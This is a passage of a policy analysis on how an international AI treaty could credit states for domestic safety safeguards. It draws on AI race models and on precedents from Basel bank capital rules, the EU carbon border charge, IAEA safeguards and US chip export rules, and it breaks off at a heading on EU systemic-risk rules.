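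Compute is also growing quickly for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Data Insights* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also estimates that the world's total stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, a rate at which 40 per cent growth takes less than four months. Most of this growth would happen without an adjustment, so the break-even figure applies only to the extra compute an adjustment causes. But rising compute would soon offset a single improvement in safeguards. If A's compute tripled every year, A would have to raise m from 0.3 to 0.77 after one year and 0.92 after two to keep its net risk at 70. By then, m would be in the range where small errors distort net risk most.

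### Help for one competitor in a race

An adjustment can also affect safety in states that receive no credit. If A's developers face lighter duties than B's, they gain an advantage, much as if someone had subsidised their compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied such subsidies in a model of competitors racing to develop a dangerous technology. Each competitor buys compute and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ), with these results:

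p = b × Xₚ^β

s = a × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is the performance of the competitor's system, and the competitor's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. Safety, s, is the odds that the system avoids a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one. The constants a and b measure how productive the competitor's research is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. The parameter θ measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe.

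The winner receives a prize, but a disaster would destroy it and harm every competitor. Each competitor chooses the level of spending that is best for itself, given what the others spend.

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that if a competitor doubles its spending on both performance and safety when compute becomes cheaper, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − βθ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the chance of avoiding a disaster starts at 80 per cent. If θ is 1.5, s is multiplied by 0.84 and the chance falls to 77 per cent. If θ is 0.5, s is multiplied by 1.19 and the chance rises to 83 per cent.

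Jensen and colleagues found that the same threshold applies when identical competitors adjust their spending freely, with cheaper compute lowering safety if θ is greater than α/β. A treaty that gave every state the same reduction could therefore make all of them less safe. It is unclear whether θ exceeds α/β for AI, because there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

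A subsidy for only one competitor has a different effect, which depends on how much the competitors differ in caution. In the model, a cautious competitor believes that a is low, meaning that safety takes a lot of compute, and a careless one believes that safety is easy. In one set of simulations, one competitor knew the true value of a and the other overestimated it. A subsidy then halved the price of compute for one of them. When the overestimate was large enough, subsidising the cautious competitor was always safer than subsidising the careless one. Subsidising the cautious competitor makes the careless one less likely to win, which would be dangerous because the careless one spends too little on safety.

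When the two competitors are almost equally cautious, it matters much less which of them wins. The subsidy still puts pressure on the unsubsidised competitor, and Jensen and colleagues found that helping a slightly more cautious competitor often lowers overall safety. Their fullest explanation is for a version in which the cautious competitor expects a disaster to be worse than its rival does. The rival cuts corners to keep up, and the cautious competitor may be unable to spend enough on safety to make up for this. Subsidising the riskier competitor can then be safer, because it relieves the pressure that leads that competitor to cut corners.

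*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, supports part of this explanation. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, and were more likely to keep choosing it after both players had done so. They played a simple game, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be among governments or large companies.

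The favourable result for very different competitors also assumes that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, which may not hold for AI. The result fails if every competitor can cause one, because a careless loser is still dangerous. For loss of control, it seems more realistic to assume that every competitor can cause a disaster, since an accident could happen at any developer with capable enough models. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model for many combinations of values and did not prove them mathematically.

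A treaty reduction differs from these subsidies in several ways:

- It depends on safety. The subsidies in the model are unconditional, whereas a state would have to earn a reduction through its safety score. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer cheaper compute in return for a safety commitment, which would be a closer match. Even so, once a state has earned the reduction, it applies to compute for performance as well as for safety.
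- It is probably much smaller. A very large subsidy makes the model's outcome almost perfectly safe, because the favoured competitor gets so far ahead that it can afford to concentrate on safety. A treaty could hardly do this. A 29 per cent cut in duties lowers the total cost of compute by only 3 per cent if duties make up a tenth of it, and by 14 per cent if they make up half. In this range the model often gives unfavourable results.
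- It goes to a government. Developers gain a competitive advantage only if the government passes the saving on, for example through lower fees or fewer inspections. If the saving takes the form of fewer inspections, it may also weaken the safeguards that earned it.

A treaty body also could not tell from safety scores how much more cautious one state was than another. The gap between American and Chinese companies' grades, for example, could reflect very different beliefs about how hard safety is to achieve, or mostly different disclosure habits.

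### Crediting safety while leaving speed free

Developers also choose how fast to advance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this choice as a race between three developers, who start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and try to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They divide their compute among serving customers, capability research (which produces stronger models) and safety research. In the baseline case, they put 50 per cent into capability research and 5 per cent into safety research. The race then takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

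The 75 per cent figure is an assumption that Gan took from AI Futures Project, which had offered it "for the sake of example". Gan set the model's parameters to reproduce that figure, and set the strength of competition so that developers would choose to put half their compute into capability research. The results follow from this illustrative calibration and are not forecasts.

Gan then varied the share of compute that every developer must give to safety, with and without a common limit on research speed. The limit sets the same capability-research share for all three developers, chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

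| Compute for safety | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Putting a quarter of all compute into safety lowers the risk by 21 percentage points if developers remain free to race, while limiting speed lowers it by 69 points even if safety's share of compute stays at 5 per cent. The difference is partly because developers respond to better safety by moving faster. When safety receives a quarter of their compute, they raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, the most the model allows.

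They do so because each developer weighs the benefits of delay against its own costs. Gan adds up the danger over time as a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so 75 per cent corresponds to an H of about 1.39. A developer accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers H by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they prefer earlier rewards, κ is the strength of the advantage from arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three developers, r at 0.0025, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the threshold is about 0.083. If the developers decided together, the threshold would be 0.0025, because they would take all the danger into account and would gain nothing from overtaking one another.

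A credit for safety changes none of the terms in this expression, but it lowers the remaining danger, so another month of delay removes less of it and more often fails to reach the threshold. In a related test, Gan made safety research 25 per cent more productive. The chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 75 to 63 per cent if developers had kept their original speed, but they sped up and it fell only to 66 per cent. Across the larger improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. Gan likewise concludes that audits under the US Joint Commitment may improve safety but would not slow the race.

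A realistic speed limit would probably achieve less than the contrast between 53.6 and 4.1 per cent suggests. With safety research at 5 per cent of compute, the common limit cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent and lengthens the process from 18 months to 69. If the limit could delay the final stage by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent, not far below the 53.6 per cent from more safety research alone. The model may also overestimate how much developers would speed up, because it leaves out their revenue from customers. Developers that used 25 per cent of their compute for safety and 75 per cent for capability research would have none left to serve those customers.

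The size of the reduction also depends on the assumed level of danger. When Gan recalibrated the model to a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common limit still reduced that chance, to 3.8 per cent, but the gap between racing and the common limit shrank from 69 percentage points to 21.

A treaty metric based on total compute would miss the faster racing, because a developer's total stays the same when it moves chips from serving customers to capability research. If the developer also spends more on safety, its score rises and its state's recorded risk falls, even though dangerous capabilities will arrive sooner. A metric based on capability would change only after the stronger models existed. To reflect the shift earlier, the base measure would have to give extra weight to compute used for capability research.

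Gan's compute-allocation model shows that the source of the extra compute for safety also matters. It uses the same assumptions about danger, but a regulator controls a single developer, so no rival pushes it to speed up. If the regulator takes compute from customers and leaves capability research at 50 per cent, raising safety's share from 5 to 14.8 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 per cent without delaying any new capability. Concentrating the safety work early lowers it to 51 per cent, with the same loss to customers and still no delay. That is slightly lower than the chance when racing developers put a quarter of their compute into safety.

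Taking the compute from capability research reduces the hazard by 25 per cent more per unit than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives safety research more time, but customers then wait longer for better models. Gan finds that customers are usually the cheaper source if they can use most of the compute that becomes free when the research ends. Capability research is cheaper if it already takes more than about 64 per cent of compute. Anthropic may be above that level, since its accounts imply that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be lower. A safety score that counted only safety compute would give a developer the same credit for using either source.

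Counting safety compute is difficult because much research improves both safety and capability. AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish nearly all the code and results from their required safety research. A company that used this compute for capability research would then bear the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The group suggests eventual minimums of 70 per cent of compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety, which would leave only 5 per cent for other research. A treaty could make such a limit a condition of any safety credit, so that developers could not earn the credit and then speed up.

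### Slowing down in one country

Crediting a state for a speed limit can reward a policy that raises global risk if no other state adopts it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies a similar calibration to a leading country and a follower six months behind. If both race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the leader caps the monthly risk that its developers may create, the danger from its own AI falls from 75 to 65 per cent, ignoring the follower. But if the follower continues at full speed, the chance of a global catastrophe rises to 97 per cent.

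This happens because the cap slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most capable and the monthly danger is highest, so the follower can catch up then. The result depends on the assumption that the danger in both countries ends once either one completes the final stage. It also conflicts with AI Futures Project's view that late slowdowns are the most valuable, although that group also wants the United States to stay ahead of China. If the model is right, a rule that made the world more dangerous would improve the leader's score on a national risk metric. Fixing the shares at 5 per cent for capability research and 25 per cent for safety works much better in the model because it spreads the delay over the whole period. Global risk then falls to 41 per cent even if the follower races.

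The risk falls much further if both countries stop capability research and continue their safety work. In the model, a joint pause of 36 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 2.3 per cent, or to 1.6 per cent if the follower also matches the leader's safety research. But the agreement becomes harder to maintain over time because compute keeps growing during the pause. A country that secretly resumed research would catch up faster, and the other would have less time to respond.

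In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after 18.9 months. A verified duty to match safety research extends this to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries and gives each less reason to cheat. These figures depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. Still, the same mechanism could reward safety without a discount on compute, because each country's safety work makes the agreement more valuable to the other without earning either one permission to build more or move faster.

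## How other regimes give credit for domestic safeguards

Regulators in banking, trade, aviation and nuclear energy have long had to decide how much to rely on precautions they do not control. Bank supervisors scale a bank's capital requirement to the bank's own estimate of its risk, and the EU deducts carbon costs a producer has already paid abroad from its carbon charge on imports. Other regimes certify whole countries, vary how often inspectors visit, or let trusted buyers purchase more of a restricted product. The bank rules most closely resemble a safety adjustment, and researchers know the most about their results.

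### Scaling: banks' estimates of their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mostly its shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. Regulators multiply each loan by a risk weight, add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets, and require capital equal to a percentage of that total. If the requirement is 8 per cent, a €100 loan needs €8 of capital at a risk weight of 100 per cent and €4 at a weight of 50 per cent. Like R = E × h × (1 − m), the calculation multiplies an amount that inspectors can count by a judgement about how dangerous each unit is.

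The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international standards. Its Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks either use standard risk weights or, with their supervisor's approval, derive weights from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. Regulators hoped to stop penalising banks for holding safe assets and to encourage better risk management.

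Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used German loan records to study what banks did with this freedom. Supervisors approved the new models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank could have some loans under its own models and others under standard weights. According to a summary with the same title (Haselmann and Vig, 2015), loans under the banks' own models had lower reported default probabilities and lower risk weights than loans whose models were awaiting approval, yet they defaulted more often and lost more money. The pattern held in every year up to 2012.

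Banks might have moved their riskier portfolios to their own models first, so the researchers also compared loans to the same firm in the same year. The firm's reported default probability was still lower for loans under a bank's own model, and the error in the estimate was larger. Yet banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the risk was higher than they had reported.

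In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that banks' internal estimates understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. A bank with 10,000 loans and a reported default probability of 1 per cent would expect 100 defaults but have 150 to 200. Underreporting was greatest among the banks that gained most from it. Banks that adopted the models also increased lending by about 9 per cent relative to those that did not. A state with a higher safety score might similarly build more compute. Compliance was expensive, so only the larger banks took part.

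A treaty body would find it harder to detect underreporting by states. The researchers could detect the banks' underreporting because many firms default even in an ordinary year, but AI catastrophes are too rare to reveal that a state had reported only half its true risk.

Another test from banking does not depend on losses. For a 2013 study, the Basel Committee had 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions assess the same hypothetical loans. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) reports that the differences in their estimates would have kept 22 of the banks within one percentage point of a 10 per cent capital ratio and moved others by as much as two points. An AI treaty body could copy this exercise by sending one model to several national testing institutes and comparing their scores. The differences would show how much a national score depends on the institute that produced it.

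Closer supervision reduced the problem in banking, but material differences between banks remained after the European Central Bank's largest supervisory project, which reviewed banks' models between 2016 and 2021. The review produced more than 5,000 findings and added about €275 billion to risk-weighted assets, an increase of roughly 12 per cent for the models reviewed.

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a blunter limit, the output floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method would give, so a low estimate can reduce them by at most 27.5 per cent. In the committee's own example, a bank's approved methods give risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standard method gives 140. The bank must therefore use 101.5, which is 72.5 per cent of 140. At a requirement of 8 per cent, its required capital rises from 6.08 to 8.12, still below the 11.2 it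 would need under the standard method.

An equivalent floor for AI would limit the reduction to 27.5 per cent of gross risk. The table applies this floor to State A, which has 100 units of gross risk.

| A's safety score | Recorded risk without a floor | Recorded risk with a 72.5% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 72.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 72.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 72.5 |

The floor protects the treaty body from its largest errors. If A's score is 0.5 but the true m is 0.3, the body records 72.5 units instead of 50, much closer to the true figure of 70. However, the floor also removes the incentive in the earlier example, in which A saved $40 million a year by raising m from 0.3 to 0.5. Under this floor, A gains nothing from a score above 0.275, whether or not the improvement is real. A lower floor would restore some of the incentive but also allow larger errors, so the right level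 depends on how accurate the scores are.

Basel's floor applies to a bank's total, so a very low estimate for one type of risk can go unchecked if the others are high enough. A treaty would do better to set a separate floor for each type of harm. Otherwise, a state with a good record on misuse could claim a large reduction for loss of control, where the evidence is weakest.

The floor has also been slow to take effect. According to Arnal and Lannoo, the EU began at 50 per cent in 2025 and will reach 72.5 per cent in 2030, with temporary exceptions for some loans that could last until 2036. The UK plans to apply its final Basel rules from January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). European banks want several of the exceptions made permanent, while the European Central Bank's supervisors have warned governments not to cut capital requirements in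 the name of competitiveness. Thirteen years would be too long for an AI treaty to wait for a limit that its members had already agreed.

The US proposal of March 2026 would remove the Basel III floor, but it would also stop banks from using most of their own models for credit and operational risk, leaving little for a floor to limit. Arnal and Lannoo therefore think the news report *US blows the floors off Basel III* is misleading when it presents the proposal as abandoning a limit that American regulators had fought to include. A treaty body has the same choice. It could accept states' scores and limit their effect, or apply one standard calculation to every state and give up on rewarding careful ones.

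### Deduction: carbon prices paid abroad

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) gives credit for carbon prices paid abroad, which is a much simpler basis for credit than low risk. Importers of carbon-intensive goods, such as steel, cement and fertiliser, have to buy certificates for the emissions released in making them. If the producer has already paid a carbon price in its own country, the importer can hand over fewer certificates.

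The European Union's regulation sets strict conditions, allowing the reduction only for a price that the producer has "effectively paid", after subtracting any rebate or other compensation. Someone independent of both the importer and the foreign government must certify the documents, and the importer must keep evidence of the actual payment. The European Commission added detailed rules in November 2026. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that these rules recognise carbon-pricing systems in China, India, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and several other countries. A system qualifies only if it is mandatory for producers and covers exports as well as goods sold domestically.

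Even when the EU recognises a foreign carbon price, the reduction for importers may be small, because the EU subtracts the value of the free emission allowances that many governments give companies. Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026) explains that only allowances Chinese companies have paid for may count. Suppose a shipment of steel carries 1,000 tonnes of emissions, the foreign carbon price is €20 a tonne and a CBAM certificate costs €80. If the producer bought all its allowances, it would pay €20,000, and the importer would need 250 fewer certificates. If the government gave away nine-tenths of the allowances, the producer would pay €2,000, and the importer would need only 25 fewer.

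A payment is easier to verify than a safety score because the producer and its government both have a record of it, which the certifier can compare with bank statements and allowance transactions. It is also in money, like the EU charge it reduces, so the only conversion needed is an exchange rate. Most importantly, nobody has to judge whether the foreign carbon price reduced emissions. The EU counts the tonnes separately, and a cleaner steelworks pays less because it has fewer tonnes to declare.

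AI has no equivalent count of tonnes, so a deduction for AI could copy only half of this design. In the earlier example, a treaty charges State A $2 million a year for each of its 100 units of risk. Suppose A already taxes its developers $0.5 million a unit but returns $0.4 million of that in research grants. Under the EU's method, the treaty body would deduct the net $0.1 million a unit, cutting A's bill from $200 million to $190 million. A's recorded risk would rightly stay at 100, because paying a tax does not make a model safer. A state that relied on strict inspections instead of taxes would get no deduction, even if its inspections worked better.

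A deduction also makes sense only if the charge is meant to make developers pay for the risk they create. If the treaty body needs the money for inspectors or safety research, a tax that A keeps does not replace A's contribution.

The EU's approach to missing evidence may be more useful for AI than the deduction itself. From 2027 the Commission may publish default carbon prices for countries with carbon-pricing rules, and it can set them conservatively. An importer that uses default figures for its emissions has to use the default price too. A treaty body could give a low default score to any state that refused to open its developers to inspection, and the state would have to provide evidence to get a higher one.

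It is too early to tell how well the deduction works, because certificate sales for 2026 imports don't begin until 1 February 2027 (Silva, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, 2026). So far the main dispute has been over the EU's right to impose the charge, not over the size of deductions. India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the charge is unilateral (Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, 2026), and tensions rose again at the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. A treaty would avoid this objection if the states subject to the deduction rules had agreed to them.

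### Certification: a pass mark for whole countries

A treaty could avoid estimating m by requiring only that each state meet a minimum standard. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. To be certified, a state would have to adopt the international standards in its own law and be able to enforce them reliably.

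In one version of the standards, each state would run three licensing schemes, covering models above a compute threshold (for example, 10²⁴ FLOP), companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, which would reduce the risk of international inspectors passing trade secrets to a rival state.

The certificate would matter because market access would depend on it. Participating states would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Punishing a violator usually takes political effort, so each government is tempted to leave it to others. If the bans were already in every member's law, it would instead take political effort to avoid enforcing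 them. Belfield's proposed chip agreement would work similarly, since only states with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import the most advanced chips.

The proposal borrows from three regimes. In aviation, the US regulator can bar a country's airlines if their government's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. In shipping, ports can detain or refuse ships from states that break the rules of the International Maritime Organization. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, assesses countries on eleven outcomes as well as their laws, and puts those with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Trager and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

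A pass mark makes most scoring errors harmless, because they rarely change the result unless a state is near the mark. Suppose states need 60 points out of 100, and auditors' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. A state that deserves 75 would wrongly fail about once in 700 audits, but a state that deserves 62 would fail about a third of the time.

The consequences are severe for those states. If certification earned a fixed 20 per cent reduction in recorded risk, State A would save $40 million a year by scoring 60 and nothing by scoring 59. Losing access to foreign chips or customers would cost far more. An all-or-nothing threshold like this encourages weak states to improve until they pass, but gives strong states no reason to go further. It also pressures auditors to pass any powerful state that comes close. In finance, the grey list makes the threshold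 less abrupt by giving countries a warning stage, and an AI treaty could include one too.

The threat of exclusion would work less well against the states that matter most. A small state that lost access to American chips would have few alternatives, but other members would seriously harm themselves by shutting out the United States or China. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade that weakens the whole agreement. They also note that powerful states shared an interest in aviation safety and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, while their interests in AI diverge.

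Certification would be a crude but defensible safety adjustment. Auditors can check fairly reliably that a state has a licensing law, a regulator with powers and a record of inspections, and with a single pass mark, nobody has to estimate how much risk each of these removes. The single pass mark also limits the size of any credit, because a certificate shows only that a state has reached the minimum.

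### Inspection: nuclear safeguards tailored to each state

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors traditionally followed uniform criteria for each type of facility, so two states with similar reactors could expect similar inspections. Under the state-level concept, the agency looks at each state as a whole. Analysts identify the plausible ways that state could obtain material for a weapon, set objectives for detecting each one, and choose inspections to meet those objectives.

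The analysis takes into account the state's nuclear industry, its cooperation with inspectors and the quality of its own system for tracking nuclear material. A state with reliable domestic controls can therefore receive fewer routine inspections. This is the clearest existing example of international credit for national oversight. The credit affects only the inspections, and the state still has to declare its nuclear material and accept safeguards on it.

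Governments worried about how much discretion this gave the agency. They asked which states it would treat this way and whether it could collect and vet all the necessary data (Carnegie Endowment, 2014). Russia asked whether information from third parties would make safeguards biased and subjective. The IAEA (2014) responded with a long document on the method, including a section on consistency and non-discrimination.

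Russia, one of the agency's most important member states, still did not accept the method as legitimate. It kept asking for a comprehensive report that the governing board could vote on. In 2026, after the method had been in use for more than a decade, the Russian Mission to the UN was saying that the state-level approaches would be "merely an experiment" until the board received one.

Russia has political reasons to object to the concept, but it did not cause all of the concept's problems. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues write in *IAEA Safeguards*, a joint paper by experts from Russia and the United States, that the concept has made it harder for the agency to reach its conclusions. They point to difficulties in making decisions, managing information and evaluating whether safeguards are effective. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, raises the use of intelligence as another problem in an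 interview with Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA safeguards under pressure*. The agency cannot independently verify what an intelligence service tells it. Rauf also recalls that much of the push for the concept came from the United States, including its nuclear weapons laboratories, so the concept became part of the rivalry between Washington and Moscow.

An AI inspectorate would probably face a worse version of this dispute, because its inspectors would have to judge things like the quality of a company's internal controls, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. The United States and China would also supply most of the intelligence about each other's developers. Rauf's account suggests a sensible rule, which is that inspectors may ask questions based on intelligence but need their own evidence before going further. A treaty could further reduce inspectors' discretion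 by listing the factors they may consider and requiring the reasons for each state's schedule to be published.

Fewer inspections also make inspectors more likely to miss a violation. If they arrive at random times, six times a year on average, they have a 63 per cent chance of visiting during a violation that lasts two months. If a good safety record halves the number of visits, the chance falls to 39 per cent. That may be acceptable for a state whose own regulator would probably catch the violation, but not for one whose regulator is less effective than its record suggests. But the inspectorate can easily correct the mistake by restoring the visits as soon as it has doubts.

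### Access: chips in return for security

The US government made the most direct attempt to offer AI capacity in exchange for safeguards. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced chips and certain AI models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while giving access to buyers and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures.

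The rule divided countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few limits, and the third tier, which included China, could not buy the chips. Countries in the middle tier could increase their allowances, which 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Allowance (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
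| Small purchases, with no licence and outside the national limit | 1,700 |
| Companies without security validation, combined | 50,000 per country |
| The same companies, if their government had a formal agreement with the US | 100,000 per country |
| A company that met strict security requirements | 320,000 |

Nobody knows whether these offers would have improved security. According to Kharon, a risk-analysis company, the bureau dropped the rule as "burdensome" in May 2025, 48 hours before most of it was to apply, and turned to narrower controls aimed mainly at China. Any company that had spent money to qualify for the larger allowance lost the benefit.

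Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* pointed out that in early 2026 the bureau had still not formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect then, though the bureau was not enforcing it.

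Three later US measures do not restore a published scale on which other countries can earn more chips through better security. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review export licences for certain chips. Baker McKenzie says officials would now consider some sales to China case by case, apparently on condition that the chips first incurred a 25 per cent US tariff. A March 2026 draft would have required buyers of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips to get authorisation before applying for a licence, but the bureau withdrew it, according to Fudan University. The American AI Exports Program promotes sales of complete American AI systems abroad.

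Rewarding safeguards with chips has the drawback of increasing E. If a country with an m of 0.3 doubled its chips from 50,000 to 100,000, it would have to raise m to 0.65 to keep its net risk the same. Security commitments mostly address theft. Suppose theft makes up a quarter of a country's gross risk of 100, and the country's existing precautions do nothing to prevent it. Even perfect security would raise m only from 0.3 to 0.55, and with twice the compute, the country's net risk would rise from 70 to 90.

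The calculation may overstate global risk. If the supply of chips is fixed, somebody else might have bought the extra 50,000 had the country not done so, and putting them in a secure data centre instead of an insecure one would lower total risk. A treaty that capped worldwide compute and gave safer states larger shares would not add compute overall, although it would still help those states pull ahead.

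The rule's short life also shows a weakness of credit that depends on one government. States and companies will pay for expensive safeguards only if they expect the reward to last as long as the investment. A treaty with fixed review dates and a notice period would be more dependable than a regulation that a new administration can stop enforcing just by announcing it.

### Evidence, disputes and limits

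The five forms can be combined. A treaty could require certification before a state claimed any reduction and then apply an output floor to the claim. With a floor of 72.5 per cent, a certified State A would record at least 72.5 of its 100 units. If auditors wrongly certified it, the error would be worth at most $55 million a year out of $200 million. States that refused inspection would receive conservative default scores, as in the carbon border charge. The combination would still need a safety score, but the score would matter much less.

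| Form of credit | Evidence needed | Room for dispute | Limit on the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling (Basel bank rules) | Banks' estimates of default, which supervisors approve and can later compare with actual defaults | Wide, since banks can assess identical loans differently | At most 27.5% below the standard calculation |
| Deduction (EU carbon border charge) | Independently certified records of payment, net of rebates | Narrow on amounts, wider on which policies count and on the charge itself | The price actually paid |
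| Certification (proposal by Trager and colleagues) | An audit of a state's laws and its capacity to enforce them | Greatest for states near the pass mark and for powerful states | All or nothing, with no extra credit above the minimum |
| Inspection (IAEA state-level concept) | Declarations, inspection results, analysis of the state's capabilities and information from third parties | Wide, because it relies on the agency's judgement and on intelligence it cannot verify | Fewer inspections, with the duty to declare material unchanged |
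| Access (US AI Diffusion Rule) | Security vetting of companies and agreements between governments | Narrow on quantities, wide on which country belongs in which tier | Fixed chip allowances, which the US can withdraw |

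## Which treaty duties should depend on risk after safeguards

Each regime in the previous section gives credit for safeguards on one obligation, such as a bank's capital or the number of nuclear inspections, and leaves others unchanged. An AI treaty could likewise base some duties on risk before safeguards (gross risk) and others on risk after safeguards (net risk), depending on how much harm a wrong safety score would do before anyone could correct it.

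| Duty | Stronger basis |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Gross risk |
| Incident reporting | Gross risk |
| Inspection | Gross risk for a minimum number of visits, net risk for the rest |
| Limits on training | Gross risk |
| Funding of safety research | Net risk, with a cautious estimate of m |
| Compensation | Actual damage after an incident; cautious net risk for advance payments into a fund |

Three objections to net risk explain most of these choices. A state can withdraw safeguards quickly, crediting a safeguard that the treaty already requires may count it twice, and a single estimate of m does not show what happens when safeguards fail.

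### How quickly safeguards can disappear

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI safety required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the US government and share their safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day in office, in January 2025, but American companies still had the same chips and models. Compute takes much longer to change than a rule like this. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

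The order mainly gave the government information, so revoking it did not remove any model's safeguards. The case shows that oversight can end in a day, but it is weaker evidence about m. Developer practice can also change quickly, as the weakened pause pledges showed. Suppose a treaty body gives State A, which has 100 units of gross risk, a score of 0.5, and A's government then repeals rules that contributed 0.3 to that score. A's true risk rises at once from 50 units to 80, but its duties stay at the level for 50 until the next review.

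Legislation is harder to undo than an executive order, but governments can still delay it. The EU has postponed its rules for some high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Oversight can also tighten suddenly. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026.

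A treaty could require any state that claims credit for its safeguards to give notice before it removes one, and return the state to its gross-risk duties on the day of removal. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement that limits AI, and the same period might work here. This would protect duties that the treaty body can restore, such as payments and inspections. It would not help with a model the state had already trained under a higher limit, because the model would still exist.

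### Credit for safeguards the treaty already requires

Suppose the treaty obliges every state to make its developers use safeguards that remove 30 per cent of their risk. A metric based on net risk would also reduce a complying state's other duties by 30 per cent, which would reward the state for doing what it had already promised.

One reply is to credit only safeguards beyond the minimum. State A's safeguards leave 50 units of risk, whereas the minimum would leave 70. The treaty body could subtract the extra 20 units from A's gross risk of 100 and record 80, or multiply the gross risk by 50/70 and record 71. If State C had 60 units of gross risk and just met the minimum, it would stay at 60 under either method.

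The reply works if states pay a fixed price for each recorded unit of risk, because C gets no discount and A gets one only for its additional effort. If states instead share a fixed total in proportion to recorded risk, the multiplication method doesn't change their shares. A would bear 54 per cent of the total and C 46 per cent, as they would with full credit, because the method scales both states' net risk by the same factor. Subtraction would raise A's share to 57 per cent.

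Even with a fixed price, the treaty body would have to assign the minimum a value of m. Treaty rules are likely to specify tests, licences and reports, and nobody has measured what fraction of risk these remove. The reply also gives the safest states a reason to resist stricter rules. If the treaty raised the minimum from 0.3 to 0.5, A would lose all its credit without changing anything, so it would benefit from keeping the minimum low. Phasing out the old credit over several years would reduce this problem.

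Crediting only the excess is therefore a workable way to set payments, but it would overstate A's risk, listing it at 71 or 80 units when A poses 50. A treaty body that used this method should publish a separate estimate of net risk that counts every effective safeguard.

### How the EU decides whether a model poses systemic risk

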